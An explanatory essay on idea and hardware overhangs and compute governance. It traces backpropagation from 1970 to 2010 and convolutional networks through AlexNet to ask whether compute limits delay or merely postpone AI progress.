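# Idea overhangs: algorithms that wait for computing power, and whether compute limits can hold them back

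## What it means for an algorithm to wait for computing power

Artificial intelligence (AI) depends on three technical inputs: data, algorithms and computing power (compute). They have not advanced in step. Researchers published some of the methods behind today's AI systems years or decades before computers were fast enough to make them useful. An idea overhang is a stock of known algorithms that would give large gains if more compute were available. In other cases, fast computers existed long before anyone found the algorithm that made good use of them.

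The distinction matters for policy because governments now restrict who may have compute. If researchers already have good algorithms and lack only the machines, limiting their compute might prevent progress, or it might only postpone it and lead to a jump when the limit ends. Some progress might also continue despite the limit. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), which tested algorithms on small language models (programs that learn to predict text), concluded that hardware restrictions may slow progress but cannot prevent every gain from better algorithms.

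### Neural networks and the cost of training them

Most of the algorithms in question concern neural networks. A neural network turns input numbers into output numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the results, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the output to the next layer. Training starts with random weights, runs examples through the network and computes the loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process many times. For a language model, the loss measures how badly the network predicts the next piece of a text.

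Nearly all of this work is arithmetic on decimal numbers, so the usual unit of compute is one such operation, a FLOP (floating-point operation). A training run uses a total number of FLOP, while a chip delivers a certain number per second (FLOP/s). Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 FLOP/s, running at full speed for a hundred days, would perform about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Real clusters perform considerably fewer, because chips sit idle while data moves between them. Training is the most compute-intensive part of developing a system, as Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) explain in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. The compute it needs rises with the number of weights and the amount of data.

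Compute also gives a way to say how much an algorithm is worth. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, set out the calculation for techniques that developers add to a model after its main training, and the same logic works for other algorithms:

1. Train a model the old way with compute C, as efficiently as possible, and record its performance.
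2. Spend the same C with the new technique added, and record the better performance.
3. Estimate C′, the compute that the old way would have needed to match that better performance.
4. Divide. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

Suppose that with 10^21 FLOP, the old method reaches a loss of 3.0 and the new method reaches 2.8, and that the old method would need 5 × 10^21 FLOP to reach 2.8. The gain is 5, because the new method reaches 2.8 with a fifth of the compute.

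A gain of 5 on one test means that the technique helps as much as five times the compute on that test, but not necessarily overall. Davidson and colleagues worked from other people's published results and could often give only a lower bound. For example, Toolformer, a fairly small language model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat the much larger GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain on those tests is above 20. Gains can also vary widely between tests. OpenAI's InstructGPT, a model trained on human examples and preferences, had a gain of more than 3,900 at following instructions and none on many standard language tests.

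The gain can also depend on scale. Asking a model to reason step by step typically helps a big model more than a small one, though Davidson and colleagues did not try to quantify this effect. An algorithm is scale-dependent if its compute-equivalent gain grows with the compute used, and scale-neutral if the gain stays about the same. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* classes layer normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a steady range, as scale-neutral. It sped up the much smaller networks of 2016, and developers still use it.

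The clearest case of a good idea going unused is a scale-dependent algorithm, because a researcher with a small computer will try it, see no benefit and drop it. A scale-neutral algorithm can also go unused, because doubling the efficiency of a system that is a thousand times too weak to be useful still leaves it five hundred times too weak. How much recent progress came from each kind is an empirical question. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that most of the innovations it tested brought small, scale-neutral gains, which account for only a minor share of total progress.

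### How "overhang" changed its meaning

The older phrase is "hardware overhang", which dates back at least to December 2008, when Eliezer Yudkowsky used it in *Hard takeoff* to argue that AI might improve very abruptly. Processors then ran at two billion steps a second, compared with perhaps a hundred for a neuron, but nobody knew how to turn that speed into thinking. Yudkowsky wrote that because hardware was so far ahead of theory, getting AI right could produce "a huge, discontinuous jolt". *Future technology merger or trainwreck* (2011) quotes Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, making the same argument that every year without the right algorithm adds to the surplus of hardware the first AI will run on.

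In *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), the futures researcher Anders Sandberg, reporting on a talk with Carl Shulman, explained why it matters whether hardware or software is the bottleneck. If hardware is the bottleneck, the first human-level AI will need nearly all the computing power any project can afford. No machines will be left to run extra copies, and the supply of chips will limit how fast progress can continue. If software is the bottleneck, hardware will already be more than sufficient when the final insight comes, so it will be possible to run many copies of the AI, or much faster ones. Sandberg concluded that an early AI should arrive fairly smoothly, and that it is hard to argue coherently for an arrival that is both late and smooth.

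More chips release the gains from an idea overhang, and a shortage of chips holds them back. In a hardware overhang, the chips already exist and a new algorithm releases the gains. The LessWrong wiki's entry on "computing overhang" gives an example of how much an algorithm can get out of existing machines. A standard production-planning problem could be solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000.

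Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought hardware overhang to a wide audience. Bostrom treats the growth rate of a machine's intelligence as the effort applied to improving it divided by "recalcitrance", the difficulty of improving it further. Hardware could make recalcitrance low, according to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 6*, because a project might grow by orders of magnitude by buying more machines. A companion summary, *Superintelligence 27*, adds that fast progress in hardware looks undesirable on balance, partly because it enlarges the overhang and so leaves less time to respond.

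*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* (2018) objected that any promising project would already be running on nearly all the hardware it could get, since researchers do not leave useful machines idle for years and then switch them on at the last moment. This seems right, but it assumes that researchers are free to use the machines they can get, and by 2023 people were debating whether they should be.

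In that debate, the phrase took on a new meaning. Heninger (2023), in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, describes the worry with a thought experiment in which the world bans progress in AI capabilities for five years while chips keep improving, then lifts the ban completely, and much larger training runs begin at once. *Cruxes for overhang* (AI Impacts, 2023) defines an overhang as the extent to which leading laboratories could quickly make their systems more capable "if they wanted to and were allowed to", and measures it by the number of factors of ten by which they could scale up training. Unlike in Yudkowsky's version, where nobody had found the algorithm, the laboratories here have the algorithm and the chips but lack permission or willingness to scale up.

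Some people have also used the argument as a reason to develop AI quickly. They reason that if the best AI systems always use most of the world's suitable hardware, no large surplus can build up. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued along these lines in 2023. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025), in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, reply that Altman then set about building far more hardware, which undercuts the argument. They add that racing does not remove the overhang where building an AI takes more compute than running it, because the end of training frees a large amount of hardware to run many copies.

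By then the term "overhang" was causing confusion. In *Taboo "compute overhang"*, Zach Stein-Perlman (2023) reports asking friends what "hardware overhang" meant and getting different answers. The most common was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. Stein-Perlman considered this concept useless, because very little hardware would be enough with arbitrarily good methods. To cover both the 2008 and 2023 senses, we can define a hardware overhang as existing compute that would yield large gains given a better algorithm or permission to use that compute.

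By Sandberg's reasoning, an idea overhang leads to gradual progress, because the gains arrive about as fast as chips get cheaper. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) similarly says that if the software comes first, the first powerful AI will probably be very expensive and so remain rare for a while. A legal limit on compute could make progress more abrupt, because chips and ideas could both accumulate while it was in force, and a lot of compute could become available at once when it ended.

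### Why governments limit compute

Compute governance means steering AI development by controlling access to chips or the amount of compute that developers may use. Under export controls, a government bars companies from selling advanced chips to buyers in certain countries. A compute cap is a legal or agreed limit on the number of operations a developer may use, the hardware it may hold, or the share of compute it may devote to research. Reporting thresholds are milder because they only require developers or cloud providers to tell the authorities about training runs above a set size.

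The case for regulating AI through compute is that compute is easier to control than the other inputs. An algorithm is information that anyone can copy without taking it from its first owner, whereas chips are physical objects that a seller can refuse to hand over. Sastry and colleagues also point out that compute is easy to measure and report, and that large training runs are hard to hide because they often need thousands of specialised chips in a big data centre that draws a lot of power. A handful of companies dominate several steps in making the chips, so a regulator has few places to watch.

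Sastry and colleagues count algorithmic progress among the things that could defeat compute limits. Under a cap of 10^25 FLOP, for example, an algorithm with a compute-equivalent gain of 5 lets developers reach a performance that used to take 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Scale-dependent algorithms would pose another problem. Controls on chips don't stop researchers from publishing, so ideas that need more compute than anyone may use could keep collecting in the literature, which is the condition for an idea overhang.

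### Four tests for the historical cases

Past cases can help show whether idea overhangs are common and whether they end in jumps, but they need careful handling. Once an idea has succeeded, it is easy to say that it had only lacked the computers to run it. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher quoted in a reader's comment on the 2018 critique of Bostrom, knew of no really good historical example of a single missing insight that made something important work all at once. He wrote that the first version of a key insight has nearly always turned up long before anyone needed it, or else in a weak form that people then improved over many years. The difference matters for limits on compute, because only an insight that arrives early and complete can be ready to use as soon as there is enough compute. A weak one still needs years of work, some of which may itself need compute. Four questions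 help to tell the two patterns apart.

An idea was published in usable form if a competent programmer, given the original publication and a modern computer, could have built it without inventing a major part of it. A remark that machines might one day learn from experience does not count.

An algorithm that succeeds years later under the same name may have changed a good deal. The best evidence on whether it is essentially the same algorithm comes from running the old method on new hardware and comparing it with the version that succeeded. If the old method still fails, the later changes help explain the success, and fewer ideas were ready and waiting for computing power than it seemed.

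It is hard to tell whether an algorithm was waiting for compute or for data, supporting ideas or interest, because these often improved in the same years. Sastry and colleagues attribute the start of the deep learning era, around 2010 to 2012, to the first use of graphics chips to train neural networks. But they also note that the inventors of the Transformer, the design behind current language models, had about as much data and compute as earlier researchers could have had, and they credit human expertise instead. It helps to check whether anyone with a large computer tried the idea early, and what happened.

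Judging whether an algorithm arrived suddenly requires a measure of performance and a record of how fast it was improving beforehand. If the error rate on some test had been falling by one percentage point a year and then fell by ten points at once, that drop would equal ten years of progress at the old rate, which makes it a discontinuity. A burst of publicity or investment is weaker evidence, since a system can improve steadily for years and attract attention only when it becomes good enough to use. A gradual arrival doesn't prove safety either, because compute grew fairly steadily in most of the historical record, whereas the end of a legal limit could raise it overnight.

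## Backpropagation, from 1970 to 2010

To train a neural network, a program has to calculate how much a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss. Backpropagation calculates all of these numbers in one backward sweep through the network, and developers still use it to train nearly every neural network, including language models. A Finnish student wrote the method down in 1970. In 2010, a Swiss group ran it on a graphics card, with few changes, and set a record at reading handwritten digits. Backpropagation is a strong example of an algorithm that had to wait for faster machines, but the wait was shorter than forty years, and some of what was missing had little to do with speed.

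### One backward pass instead of a million trials

Suppose a network has one input, two hidden units (units between the input and the output) and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies the input by a weight and passes on the result if it is positive, or zero otherwise. The output unit multiplies each hidden value by another weight and adds the results. The input is 2 and the desired output is 1. The weights into the hidden units are 0.5 and 1, and the weights out of them are 1 and 0.5.

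In the forward pass, the hidden values come to 0.5 × 2 = 1 and 1 × 2 = 2, so the output is 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. That is too high by 1. With half the squared error as the loss, the loss is 0.5. The backward pass then starts from the output:

1. Raising the output slightly would raise the loss at a rate equal to the error, which is 1.
2. The rate for each outgoing weight is the error times the hidden value that the weight multiplies: 1 × 1 = 1 and 1 × 2 = 2.
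3. The rate for each hidden value is the error times the weight that carries the value to the output: 1 × 1 = 1 and 1 × 0.5 = 0.5.
4. The rate for each incoming weight is the rate for its hidden unit times the input: 1 × 2 = 2 and 0.5 × 2 = 1.

Each weight then moves against its rate, here by a tenth of it.

| Weight | Before | Rate | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input to hidden unit 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.3 |
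| Input to hidden unit 2 | 1.0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Hidden unit 1 to output | 1.0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Hidden unit 2 to output | 0.5 | 2 | 0.3 |

With the new weights, the output is 1.08 and the loss is 0.0032. In a deeper network, the program repeats steps 3 and 4 for each layer, reusing the rates from the layer above. If the units apply a curved function, the program also multiplies by the slope of the curve at each unit, which later caused a lot of trouble.

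The obvious alternative to backpropagation is to nudge one weight at a time and run the network again. Raising the first weight from 0.5 to 0.51 lifts the loss from 0.5 to 0.5202, which gives the same rate of about 2. This method takes five runs for four weights, and a million and one runs for a million weights. Griewank (2012), in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, shows that for calculations built from additions and multiplications, backpropagation finds every rate with at most three times as many multiplications as the calculation itself, however many weights there are. For a million weights, that is over 300,000 times less work, so training that takes a day with backpropagation would take about nine centuries by nudging weights.

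Backpropagation is an extreme scale-dependent algorithm when compared with one-at-a-time trials. Its compute-equivalent gain is below 2 for the four-weight network and grows in proportion to the number of weights. However, it needs more memory, because the program must keep every intermediate value from the forward pass until the backward pass has used it. Griewank notes that this was a serious concern on early computers.

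### Who published what

Backpropagation is based on the chain rule of calculus, and control theorists were using closely related methods by the 1950s. Liu argues in *backstory of backpropagation* that generalising their standard technique slightly would have produced the algorithm.

Seppo Linnainmaa arrived at backpropagation by studying rounding errors. His 1970 master's thesis at the University of Helsinki asked how the small rounding errors in a long calculation affect the final result. Answering that requires the rate at which the result changes with each intermediate value. Linnainmaa worked these rates out backwards from the end of the calculation and supplied a FORTRAN program. The thesis was in Finnish. The English version, *Taylor Expansion of the Accumulated Rounding Error* (Linnainmaa, 1976), is still about rounding errors, and it discusses ways to reduce the "extensive storage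 requirements". According to Griewank, Linnainmaa never promoted the method as an efficient way to compute gradients (the full set of rates), and it drew little response until the late 1980s.

Paul Werbos connected the idea to neural networks, but people disagree about when. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, called Werbos's 1974 doctoral thesis "probably the first proper version" in a 2012 lecture, *The ups and downs of back propagation*. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a co-author of the 2010 record, gives priority to Linnainmaa in *Who invented backpropagation?* and calls the thesis's discussion of neural networks only preliminary. Werbos published an application to neural networks in 1982. According to Liu, he had failed for years to get the work into print.

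The paper that made the method famous, *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986), came four years later. By Hinton's account, he, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams reinvented the method in 1981 without knowing of Werbos's work, got a poor result on the first problem they tried, and dropped it until 1985. The paper credits David Parker and Yann LeCun with independent versions but does not mention Linnainmaa or Werbos. In a reply to Schmidhuber that Synced (2020) reported, Hinton wrote that press claims that he invented backpropagation are "completely wrong".

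Much of the dispute is about what counts as the invention. Linnainmaa has the best-documented claim to the general algorithm, and Werbos had applied it to neural networks by 1982 at the latest. Rumelhart and colleagues later showed that hidden units trained this way come to represent useful features that nobody had programmed in. One of their networks learned two family trees, one English and one Italian, from statements such as "Colin has aunt Margaret". After training on 100 of the 104 possible statements 1,500 times each, it completed the other four correctly. Some of its hidden units encoded a person's generation or branch of the family.

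Whether a usable idea was waiting depends heavily on the date. A programmer with Linnainmaa's 1970 thesis would have had working code, but would still have had to see that it could be applied to a neural network by treating the loss as the final result and the weights as the inputs. It took more than a decade for that step to appear in print in a form that other researchers took up. Readers of the 1986 paper did not have to work this out, because it gives the equations, the range of the starting weights and the step sizes. The wait for computing power therefore lasted about 24 years, from 1986 to 2010. The delay in the 16 years before that was mostly because ideas did not spread between fields.

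### Out of favour in the 1990s

Hinton said in the 2012 lecture that most serious machine-learning researchers had given up on backpropagation by the late 1990s. Companies still used it for tasks such as detecting credit card fraud, and psychologists used it to build models of the mind. But researchers could rarely get a network with several hidden layers to do anything impressive, unless it was a convolutional network, which reuses the same weights across an image.

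Many researchers moved to support vector machines, which compare a new example with stored training examples and learn only a single layer of weights. The machines took less expertise to run, gave repeatable results and had a better theory behind them. In 1995 their leading proponent, Vladimir Vapnik, bet Larry Jackel of Bell Labs that nobody would be using big networks trained with backpropagation by 2005. Jackel bet Vapnik that by 2000 there would be a theory of why such networks worked, and both men lost their bets.

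The revival began in 2006 with a new way to start training. In *To Recognize Shapes, First Learn to Generate Images*, Hinton (2006) trained the layers one at a time, without labels, to capture regularities in the output of the layer below. He then used backpropagation only to fine-tune the result. He tested the method on MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. In the version of the task that gives the program no hints about the geometry of images, the best published error rates were 1.6% for backpropagation and 1.4% for support vector machines. Layer-by-layer pre-training reduced the error to about 1.12%.

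At that point the obvious lesson was that backpropagation had lacked an algorithm, namely pre-training. Graphics cards soon changed the picture.

### Plain backpropagation on a graphics card

A graphics processor (GPU) performs the same simple operation on many numbers at once, which suits the multiplications in a neural network. Researchers had trained small networks on GPUs by 2005, but they had to express the calculations as drawing operations. In 2007 the chipmaker Nvidia released CUDA, which let them program its GPUs in a language similar to C.

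Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, measured how much GPUs sped up training. A GPU ran about 13 times faster than a two-core processor on their smallest network and about 72 times faster on their largest, so the gain was greatest for the big networks that had been out of reach. Training a network of 100 million weights went from several weeks to about a day. The earlier networks of this type that they list had between 1.6 and 3.8 million weights. Hinton's group also used GPUs, and a talk abstract, *How to learn an object recognition system with millions of parameters*, describes systems that learned about 100 million weights "in a few GPU days". Raina and colleagues trained their networks layer by layer, though, so their speed-up doesn't show whether plain backpropagation would have worked if run for long enough.

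Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) tried to answer that question in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*. They used fully connected networks and standard backpropagation, with no pre-training, and updated the weights after every image. Before each pass through the training set, they slightly rotated, stretched and warped all the images, so the network rarely trained on the same image twice. They trained five networks on a single GTX 280, the same model of graphics card that Raina and colleagues had used.

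| Units in each hidden layer | Weights (millions) | Training time (hours) | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000, 500 | 1.34 | 23.4 | 0.49% |
| 1500, 1000, 500 | 3.26 | 44.2 | 0.46% |
| 2000, 1500, 1000, 500 | 6.69 | 66.7 | 0.41% |
| 2500, 2000, 1500, 1000, 500 | 12.11 | 114.5 | 0.35% |
| Nine layers of 1000 | 8.86 | 107.7 | 0.44% |

The best network misread 35 of the 10,000 test images, or 0.35%. The previous records were 0.39% and 0.40%, both from more complicated methods. The result shows that plain backpropagation, supposedly obsolete, could match its rivals, though a gap of four images is well within chance and doesn't show that it was better. Almost all of the improvement from one network to the next came as the networks got larger.

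The card ran the forward and backward passes 40 times faster than an ordinary processor, so the best network would have taken about six months to train without it. Cireşan and colleagues estimated that processors of the late 1990s were at most a twentieth as fast as those of 2010, so the same training would have taken over ten years on one of the older processors. The family-tree network of 1986 had 576 connections, and based on the figures in the two papers, the 2010 run needed more than ten million times as many weight calculations. Rumelhart and colleagues were not trying to use their computer's full capacity, so this ratio overstates how far the hardware of 1986 fell short, but no researcher of that time could have run the 2010 experiment.

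### What else had been missing

The warped images are one reason not to attribute all of the improvement to compute. Without them, plain backpropagation had an error rate of 1.6%. In 2003 a network with one hidden layer of 800 units reached 0.70% with them, and the bigger, deeper networks of 2010 halved that. More varied training data therefore reduced errors at least as much as the larger network did. The extra data depended partly on compute, since the program made new images during training and the GPU sped up the warping about tenfold. Warping works well for digits because a slightly bent 7 is still a 7. But it can't turn a photograph of one breed of dog into a photograph of another, so for harder kinds of vision somebody had to collect and label the pictures.

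The starting weights were a subtler problem. In the backward pass, each layer multiplies the error signal by its weights, so if the weights are small, the signal almost vanishes before it reaches the bottom layer. Sepp Hochreiter had described this in 1991. Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, worked out how to prevent it. In a simplified network whose layers all have n units, each layer multiplies the variance of the signal (roughly, its squared size) by n times the variance of the weights. The usual rule was to draw weights at random between −1/√n and 1/√n, which makes that product 1/3, so five layers shrink the variance by a factor of 243. Glorot and Bengio chose the range that makes the product 1. The change takes one line of code and needs no extra compute.

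They also compared activation functions, the curves that units apply to their sums. The S-shaped sigmoid, which the 1986 paper used, runs from 0 to 1 and is nearly flat at both ends. In deep networks, training quickly pushed the top hidden layer to the flat end at 0, where the slope is so small that almost no error signal gets through. A network with four hidden layers eventually recovered, but one with five never did. The networks were then tested on naming simple shapes, all with the same training budget. Five-layer sigmoid networks were wrong 83% of the time, compared with 89% for blind guessing among the nine answers. Networks with the tanh function, a similar curve centred on zero, were wrong 27% of the time with the old starting weights and 16% with the new ones.

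This is the best evidence against a pure compute explanation, because the 1986 recipe with five hidden layers would still have failed on a faster computer. It also shows that MNIST was an easy test, since the same changes only reduced the error there from 2.21% to 1.64%.

Cireşan and colleagues avoided both problems. They used a scaled tanh that LeCun and others had recommended in 1998, and drew their starting weights between −0.05 and 0.05. For hidden layers of 500 to 2,500 units, that range gives products between about 0.4 and 2.1, close to the value of 1 that Glorot and Bengio recommend. In layers of 50 units, it would have given 0.04, and the signal would have vanished. So the width of the 2010 networks helped fix a problem that had looked like a flaw in the algorithm.

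A year later, Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011) found in *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* that deep networks of rectifiers, the positive-or-zero units in the example above, could reach their best performance without pre-training if they had plenty of labelled data. This made pre-training, the breakthrough of 2006, largely unnecessary. Rectifiers had been in the literature since 1969.

Hinton's diagnosis changed over these years. The 2006 paper lists two computational problems, the starting weights and the shortage of labelled data, but not slow computers. The abstract of another talk, *Deep Learning for Images, Soundwaves, and Character Strings*, gives much the same explanation. In the 2012 lecture, Hinton said the computers had been "thousands of times too slow", the labelled data sets hundreds of times too small and the starting weights poor. In a later version, reproduced in lecture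 slides from the University of Waterloo, the computers were millions of times too slow, the data sets thousands of times too small, the starting weights "stupid" and the activation function wrong. The shortfall probably grew because Hinton compared the past with the latest success each time. Figures like these are a poor guide to how much compute an idea needs before it becomes useful at all.

The unpopularity of neural networks may also have slowed progress. Cireşan and colleagues asked why nobody had published on training really big plain networks, and answered that deep ones had not seemed to work any better than shallow ones. Unpopularity can't explain much of the delay in the record itself, which came three years after CUDA and would have been very slow to achieve before it. But it may well have delayed fixes that take little computation to apply. A larger and more hopeful field might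 have found the right starting weights in the 1990s, since Hochreiter had already identified the problem. On the other hand, Glorot and Bengio found their answer by training many five-layer networks on up to 50 million examples each. A single run of that size took only about a tenth of the arithmetic of the 2010 record, but few people in 1995 had the computing power for such a search.

### A small jump on an old test

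The record error rate on MNIST fell from 0.40% in 2003 to 0.39% in 2006 and 0.35% in 2010. At the pace of 2003 to 2006, the 2010 step would have taken twelve years, so by that measure it was a discontinuity. But it amounted to four images on a test with little room left for improvement, and it mattered little outside the field. Many of the remaining errors were digits that people would also struggle to read. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011), in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs*, then reached 0.31% by combining several networks. The larger jump in image recognition came in 2012, with convolutional networks.

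Backpropagation was a real idea overhang from 1986 onwards. The core algorithm was in print and essentially complete, but no computer available to ordinary researchers was fast enough to show what it could do. Compute was the largest single obstacle, but the idea was also unfinished beyond its core algorithm. People found or rediscovered most of the missing parts within about five years of getting hardware that made deep networks practical to study. A limit on compute in those years would have held back those experiments as well as the results, so fewer of the gains would have been ready to use when the limit ended.

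## Convolutional networks, from 1980 to 2012

A convolutional network is a neural network that looks for the same small patterns everywhere in an image. American banks began using one to read cheques in 1996. In 2012 a much larger one, AlexNet, won an image-recognition contest by such a wide margin that most of computer vision switched to neural networks within a year or two. Convolutional networks were therefore in use for most of the time they were supposedly waiting for computing power. Until about 2010, though, they succeeded mostly on small images, such as handwritten digits, and could do little with ordinary photographs.

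### One small filter for the whole image

In a fully connected layer, every unit has its own weight for every pixel. A convolutional layer instead slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image. At each position, it multiplies each weight by the pixel underneath and adds the products. The sums form a new grid, called a feature map.

Suppose an image has 5 by 5 pixels and every row is 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, so a vertical edge separates a dark area from a light one. The filter has 3 by 3 weights, with −1 down the left column, 0 down the middle and 1 down the right.

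| Columns under the filter | Pixels in each row | Sum over three rows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 3 × (0 − 0) = 0 |
| 2 to 4 | 0, 0, 1 | 3 × (1 − 0) = 3 |
| 3 to 5 | 0, 1, 1 | 3 × (1 − 0) = 3 |

The filter also fits in three vertical positions, with the same results, so the feature map is a 3-by-3 grid with 0, 3, 3 in each row. The high values show where the edge is. If the edge moves one column to the left, the rows become 3, 3, 0. The response moves with the edge, so the network does not have to learn to detect edges separately in each part of the image.

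The nine units of this feature map share nine weights, whereas a fully connected layer of the same size would need 9 × 25 = 225. The saving grows with the size of the image. For an image of 256 by 256 pixels, the fully connected layer would need about 4.2 billion weights, while the filter would still need nine. The program still has to apply the filter at all 64,516 positions, which takes about 580,000 multiplications, so convolution reduces computation by less than it reduces the number of weights and the examples needed to learn them.

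A real layer has several filters, each with its own feature map. Pooling layers then shrink the maps, for example by averaging each block of four values, because the rough position of a feature is usually enough. Later layers combine edges into corners, strokes and larger shapes. Backpropagation, the method of the previous section, can learn all the filters with one small change, described in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998). The program first calculates the rate for each connection as if it had its own weight, then adds the rates of connections that share a weight.

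### Reading postcodes and cheques

Kunihiko Fukushima published most of this structure in 1980 as the neocognitron. A commentary on AlexNet in Communications of the ACM traces the design to David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's studies of vision in cats and monkeys. They found some cells that respond to simple features such as edges and others that respond to more specific shapes. The neocognitron had the sliding filters and the shrinking layers, but it learned without labels. Linnainmaa's thesis was ten years old in 1980, but nobody had published a way to train such a network with backpropagation.

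Yann LeCun's group at AT&T Bell Laboratories supplied the missing part. In *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition*, LeCun, Boser and colleagues (1989) trained a convolutional network with 9,760 weights on 7,291 digits from American envelopes. Training took three days on a Sun workstation, and the network misread 102 of 2,007 test digits, or 5.0%. In a companion paper, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, Le Cun, Boser and colleagues cut the network to 2,578 weights, shared among 98,442 connections. Rejecting the 9% of handwritten digits with the least confident classifications lowered its error rate to 1%. The network could classify more than 30 digits a second on a commercial signal-processing board in a personal computer.

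LeNet-5, the network in the 1998 paper, had 60,000 weights and 345,308 connections. It misread 0.95% of the MNIST test digits, and 0.8% when the training set included distorted copies. Training took two to three days on a single 200 MHz processor. LeCun and colleagues write that they did not consider such a network in 1989 because it would have needed several weeks of training and more data than they had.

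LeNet-5 was one part of the cheque reader, which also located the amount on the cheque, cut it into characters and checked that the result made sense. Banks considered such a machine worth buying if it could read half of all cheques with less than 1% wrong and pass the others to a person. Of 646 printed business cheques, the system read 82% correctly, misread 1% and rejected 17%. NCR built it into its cheque-reading machines, which were soon reading millions of cheques a day.

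### Why success on digits did not spread

Convolutional networks could show little advantage over other methods on small images. By 1998 a support vector machine, the rival method that became dominant in the 1990s, had also reached an error rate of 0.8% on MNIST. It needed tens of times as much arithmetic per digit as a convolutional network, but the images were small enough for this to be practical. LeCun and colleagues predicted that the advantage of neural networks would become more striking as training sets grew.

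Most of the field dismissed neural networks without waiting to see whether more computing power would make them work. In a commentary in *Communications of the ACM*, a computer-vision researcher who had been a sceptic recalls a joke that the words "neural networks" in a title lowered a paper's chance of acceptance at NIPS, the main neural-network conference. Vision specialists designed their features by hand and regarded MNIST as a toy problem. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton added a prologue when *Communications of the ACM* reprinted their AlexNet paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, in 2017. In it, they recall that a leading vision conference had rejected a paper by LeCun and collaborators on the grounds that a neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system.

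The idea was dormant only in that nobody had shown it working on large, varied photographs, and few people were trying. Sceptics had some evidence, because neural networks had not done well on the tests that vision researchers cared about.

### Graphics chips and a million labelled photographs

The first attempt to use graphics chips brought only a modest gain. In *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing*, Kumar Chellapilla and colleagues (2006) rearranged each convolution into one large matrix multiplication, which software libraries for ordinary processors could already do very efficiently. This change alone made the networks 2.4 to 3 times faster. A graphics chip made them 3.1 to 4.1 times faster than the original program, which was only about a third faster than the rearranged code on an ordinary processor.

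Nvidia's CUDA, released the following year, changed that. Scherer, Schulz and Behnke considered ordinary processors too slow for training on large sets of high-resolution images. In *Accelerating large-scale convolutional neural networks with parallel graphics multiprocessors*, they used CUDA to speed up training by a factor of about a hundred. In 2011, *Flexible, High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Image Classification*, by Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, reported the best published results on three tests, with error rates of 2.53% on NORB (pictures of toys), 19.51% on CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs in ten categories) and 0.35% on MNIST. Their plain, fully connected network had reached the same MNIST figure a year earlier, so digits were again a poor test of the value of convolution.

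All three tests were small. Labelled image collections typically held tens of thousands of pictures until Fei-Fei Li's group built ImageNet, which grew to more than 15 million photographs in about 22,000 categories. The group collected the pictures from the web and paid people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to label them. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, colleagues doubted that the algorithms of the time would benefit from so many images. Li continued for more than two years, at some cost to her research budget. The data set received little attention in the first couple of years after its 2009 release.

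An annual contest began in 2010, using a subset of ImageNet with 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. A program could name five categories for each test image, and its answer counted as wrong if the correct category was not among them.

### AlexNet

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered the 2012 contest with a network that had five convolutional layers, three fully connected layers and 60 million weights. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012) reports that the network trained for five to six days on two GTX 580 graphics cards, which were made for video games. Each card had only 3 gigabytes of memory, so the researchers had to split the network between the two.

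The winning entry had an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up, which used hand-designed features. The best error rate in 2010 was 28.2%, and no entry in 2011 got below 25%. The winning entry averaged the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first trained on the full collection of 15 million images. Averaging five networks trained only on the contest's images gave 16.4%. A single such network, trained on two gaming cards, reached 18.2%, which would still have won by eight percentage points.

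| | 1989 network | LeNet-5 (1998) | AlexNet (2012) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 9,760 | 60,000 | 60 million |
| Training images | 7,291 | 60,000 | 1.2 million |
| Hardware | Sun workstation | One 200 MHz processor | Two graphics cards |
| Training time | 3 days | 2–3 days | 5–6 days |

In each of these years, researchers trained about the largest network their machines could handle in a few days. AlexNet's designers wrote that its size was limited mainly by the memory of the graphics cards and by how long they were willing to train it. They expected faster chips and more data alone to improve the results.

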